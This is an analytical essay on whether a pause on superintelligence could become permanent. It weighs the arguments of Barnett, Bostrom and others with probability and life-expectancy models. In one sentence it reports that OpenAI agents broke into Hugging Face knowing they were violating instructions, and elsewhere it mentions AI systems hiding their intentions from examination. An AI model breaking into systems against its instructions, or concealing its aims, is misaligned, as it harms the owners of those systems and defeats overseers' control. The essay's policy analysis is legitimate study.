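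Asilomar's organisers kept military use off the agenda, so the conference offers no guidance on it. A separate treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month later. It has no verification system, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. Imperiale and Casadevall note that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since then, so the treaty may have helped even though a major power cheated. Governments that expect AI to decide a war would find it much harder to trust one another than they did over whales and Antarctic minerals, which were never likely to decide one.

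The most important difference is that people could meet the technical condition in all three cases. Biologists bred weaker bacteria, the IWC's scientists found a cautious way to set catch limits, and diplomats had written rules for Antarctic mining before the ban existed. If nobody can control a superintelligence, no amount of work will meet the equivalent condition. The biologists could also relax their rules after years of harmless experiments, whereas a single failed experiment with a superintelligence might be fatal.

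Of the three, the whaling moratorium comes closest to a ban whose condition for ending can't be met, since some governments would probably have rejected any plan to resume whaling. It has lasted four decades, even though three countries have openly defied it. But a whaling ban still saves most of the whales if most countries obey it, while a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if a single country or company broke it.

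## How a pause could last indefinitely, and whether that would be worth it

A halt on AI could become permanent in practice without anyone deciding to make it so, as the whaling ban arguably has. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, described how this might happen and estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by at least ten years. By advanced AI he meant systems that could do nearly all intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

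### How a short pause becomes a long one

Barnett thought governments might write an open-ended ban into law, as many have done for human cloning. They might also regulate so strictly that nobody builds anything, which he thought partly explained why American nuclear capacity had barely grown since 1990. Or they might keep extending a short pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

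Barnett expected an AI pause to be extended by default because of how hard it would be for companies to show that their systems were safe. Many people fear that an AI system could hide its intentions even from close examination. If companies had to prove safety, Barnett doubted that they could do it within decades, "or perhaps even centuries", without an incredible breakthrough in understanding what happens inside AI models. A pause could therefore last that long even without a theorem showing that control is impossible, because people might take centuries to meet a standard that is achievable in principle.

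Fear of restarting could also grow with time. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. Companies could use all of it at once when the pause ended, so capabilities might jump almost overnight. Politicians who expected this might extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump bigger. They could limit the jump by loosening restrictions gradually or by also restricting work on better chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would.

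wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on LessWrong, expects almost the opposite. On this account AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump that would be hard to end. A resumption can't easily be both explosive and starved of money, but either prospect could make a pause last longer than its supporters intended.

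A pause might last indefinitely through ordinary procrastination. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". The people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By the time those decades had passed, new people with the same reasons would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but less reliably if one international body controlled the timing. He considers a tightly enforced global agreement especially likely to become a permanent ban, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere else.

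### Whether enforcement would lead to tyranny

Barnett's main objection was that a long pause would need frightening powers of enforcement. He pointed out that governments can't even get rid of tax havens, despite a strong common interest in doing so, and a country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does. He also expected cheating to get cheaper. In 2023 a training run of 10^24 operations, the cap in MIRI's later draft, cost about $1 million, and he thought such a run might eventually be enough for human-level AI. Even a ban that raised the cost of computer hardware by 1,000% might delay AI by only a decade.

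He concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain. That state's political culture might then outlast the pause, much as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate, also feared that enforcement could lead to permanent global tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself.

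A commenter named Zach replied that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, because people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies and that governments had been growing for two centuries. This shows that tyranny is common within countries, but it is weaker evidence for a single global one. Zach seems right that the pause is more likely to collapse than to lead to global tyranny. But he answers the charge of tyranny by accepting that the pause might collapse, and if nobody can control a superintelligence, that could be fatal.

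Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract, and noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality. That evidence looks weaker now, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were violating instructions and carried on. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. That is one person's judgement, but anyone who shares it has much more reason to tolerate intrusive enforcement than Barnett had.

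### What decades without a solution would show

If governments halt development until somebody learns to control a superintelligence, and decades pass without success, people should gradually become less confident that control is possible. How much their confidence should fall depends on how quickly they would have expected to find a solution if one existed.

A simple model illustrates this, with invented numbers. Let p be the initial probability that control is achievable, and r the yearly rate at which researchers would find it if it is. If control is achievable, the chance that they still haven't found it after t years is e^(−rt). If it isn't achievable, that chance is 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that control is achievable after t years without success is

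p·e^(−rt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−rt)).

The denominator is the chance that the halt is still in force. The table starts from p = 0.8, so people begin fairly optimistic.

| Years without success | Control achievable, if r = 5% | Halt still in force, if r = 5% | Control achievable, if r = 1% | Halt still in force, if r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 49% | 77% | 85% |
| 50 | 25% | 27% | 71% | 69% |
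| 100 | 3% | 21% | 60% | 49% |

At the 5% rate, people who had waited a century would be 97% sure that control was impossible, even though nobody had proved it. They would have little reason to expect the pause ever to end.

The pause might lower r. Belrose argued that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models, and that their work had gone badly before they had capable models to study. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports a similar challenge from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked "Pause to do what?" One of Barnett's critics replied that a moratorium could let safety research continue and allow particular systems once experts judged them safe. Researchers would still have today's models, which are far more capable than those Belrose had in mind, and AI might speed up their work.

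If r falls to 1%, the pause will probably last longer, but each year of failure will be weaker evidence that control is impossible. Fifty years without success would lower the probability that control is achievable only from 80% to 71%. If the pause stopped safety research altogether, r would be zero and the probability would stay at 80% however long the pause lasted. If the pause had cut r from 5% to 1% without anyone noticing, then after fifty years people would put the probability at 25% instead of 71%, and might abandon a problem that was probably solvable.

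The constant rate is a simplification, because real research also produces partial results and dead ends that show whether a solution is getting closer. A government would therefore learn more from what researchers had tried than from how many years had passed.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Supporters of a ban sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure disease and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

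He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. People now have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

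Waiting may reduce the risk, so Bostrom then works out how long to wait. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one, and s the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%. Slower progress makes waiting less worthwhile, because more people die of other causes in the time it takes to reduce the risk by a given amount.

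In the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the remaining wait before launch gets shorter each year, because the risk falls while the threshold stays the same. A reader of the forum version was therefore mistaken to object that anyone who repeated the calculation every year would get the same delay each time and never launch.

The table gives Bostrom's results for an initial risk of 50%, the same as Irving's estimate.

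| Yearly fall in risk | All future years count equally | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Discounted, but life after launch is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Wait 29 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 6.7 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.2 years |

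The top row applies if control is impossible and the risk never falls. A temporary pause is then pointless, since it would end with the danger unchanged. The choice is between accepting the risk immediately and giving up superintelligence for good, and in this row it depends entirely on how people value future years of life. So on Bostrom's assumptions, the impossibility of control justifies a permanent ban only if the risk is also high enough.

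Bostrom's waits are probably too short even on his own terms. His model's death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people alive are far from the end of their lives. The model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a delay of a decade or two.

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they could build a superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest then, because researchers could study the actual system. This is a reasonable argument about research, but it assumes people can contain the system while they study it. If they can't, the pause would come too late. Bostrom stresses that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular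 policy.

### Who would bear the cost

Delay harms the old and the sick most, because they are least likely to live until a safer launch. Bostrom adds that poor people have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier one. This argument assumes that the benefits reach poor people. If only a few thousand billionaires got to live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would hardly change.

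Young people who are comfortable now have more reason to wait, and the generations who would never exist after an extinction have the most at stake. Bostrom's analysis leaves those generations out, which is its most controversial feature. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in a comment on the forum version that earlier generations reasoning this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, pointed out that people now alive also care about more than how long they live, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others.

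In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls that disclaimer a kind of deniability. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He may well be right that most people would be horrified by the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. But a terminally ill person might accept it, and a majority vote for delay would bind that person too.

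Modest concern for future generations makes the best wait before launch much longer. One reader recalculated Bostrom's results for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those who come later. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to eleven years, which cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

Giving future generations full weight lengthens the wait further. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk from AI with the continuing risk that something else destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of survival by no more than that year's other dangers would lower it. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The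 best wait is then about 38 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's model, and the risk from AI at launch is just under 1%.

Bostrom's own 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* went much further, concluding that a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. Barnett objected that this argument treats existing people as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation delayed for so long would be just as valuable. The essay also gives little support to a permanent ban, because it justifies delay as a way to protect a vast future that Bostrom expected advanced technology to make possible.

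### When a permanent ban would be the better choice

Suppose the risk x will never fall. Let V₁ be the value of a world where superintelligence goes well and V₀ the value of a world that never builds it, and count extinction as zero. A permanent ban is better than building if

x > 1 − V₀/V₁.

The table applies this to different values and expectations. The figures for future generations are invented for illustration.

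| Assumption | Risk above which a permanent ban is better |
|---|---|
| Only existing people count, and success gives them 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |
| The same, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| Only existing people count, and success gives them 60 years instead of 40 | 33% |
| Future generations count, and would do 90% as well without superintelligence | 10% |
| The same, but enforcing the ban makes their world a fifth worse | 28% |
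| Future generations count, but would achieve only 1% as much without superintelligence | 99% |

At Irving's 50%, a permanent ban is better in four of the six rows. In the other two, superintelligence offers something enormous that people can't get any other way. wolajacy holds roughly that view, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. Narrow AI that cured diseases would weaken this view by making a world without superintelligence better. The possibility of outcomes worse than extinction, such as permanent servitude, would also weaken it and would lower every threshold in the table.

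If the risk might fall, a long pause has an advantage over a permanent ban because people can resume once they have a safe design. But an exit condition also lets them resume by mistake. Suppose future generations would do 90% as well without superintelligence and, if control is impossible, there is a 2% chance that reviewers eventually approve a fatal design. In the updating model with r at 5%, the exit condition is worth keeping for about 62 years. After that, control is so unlikely to be possible that the expected harm from a mistaken approval outweighs the expected benefit of a correct one. With r at 1%, the exit condition is worth keeping for about 310 years.
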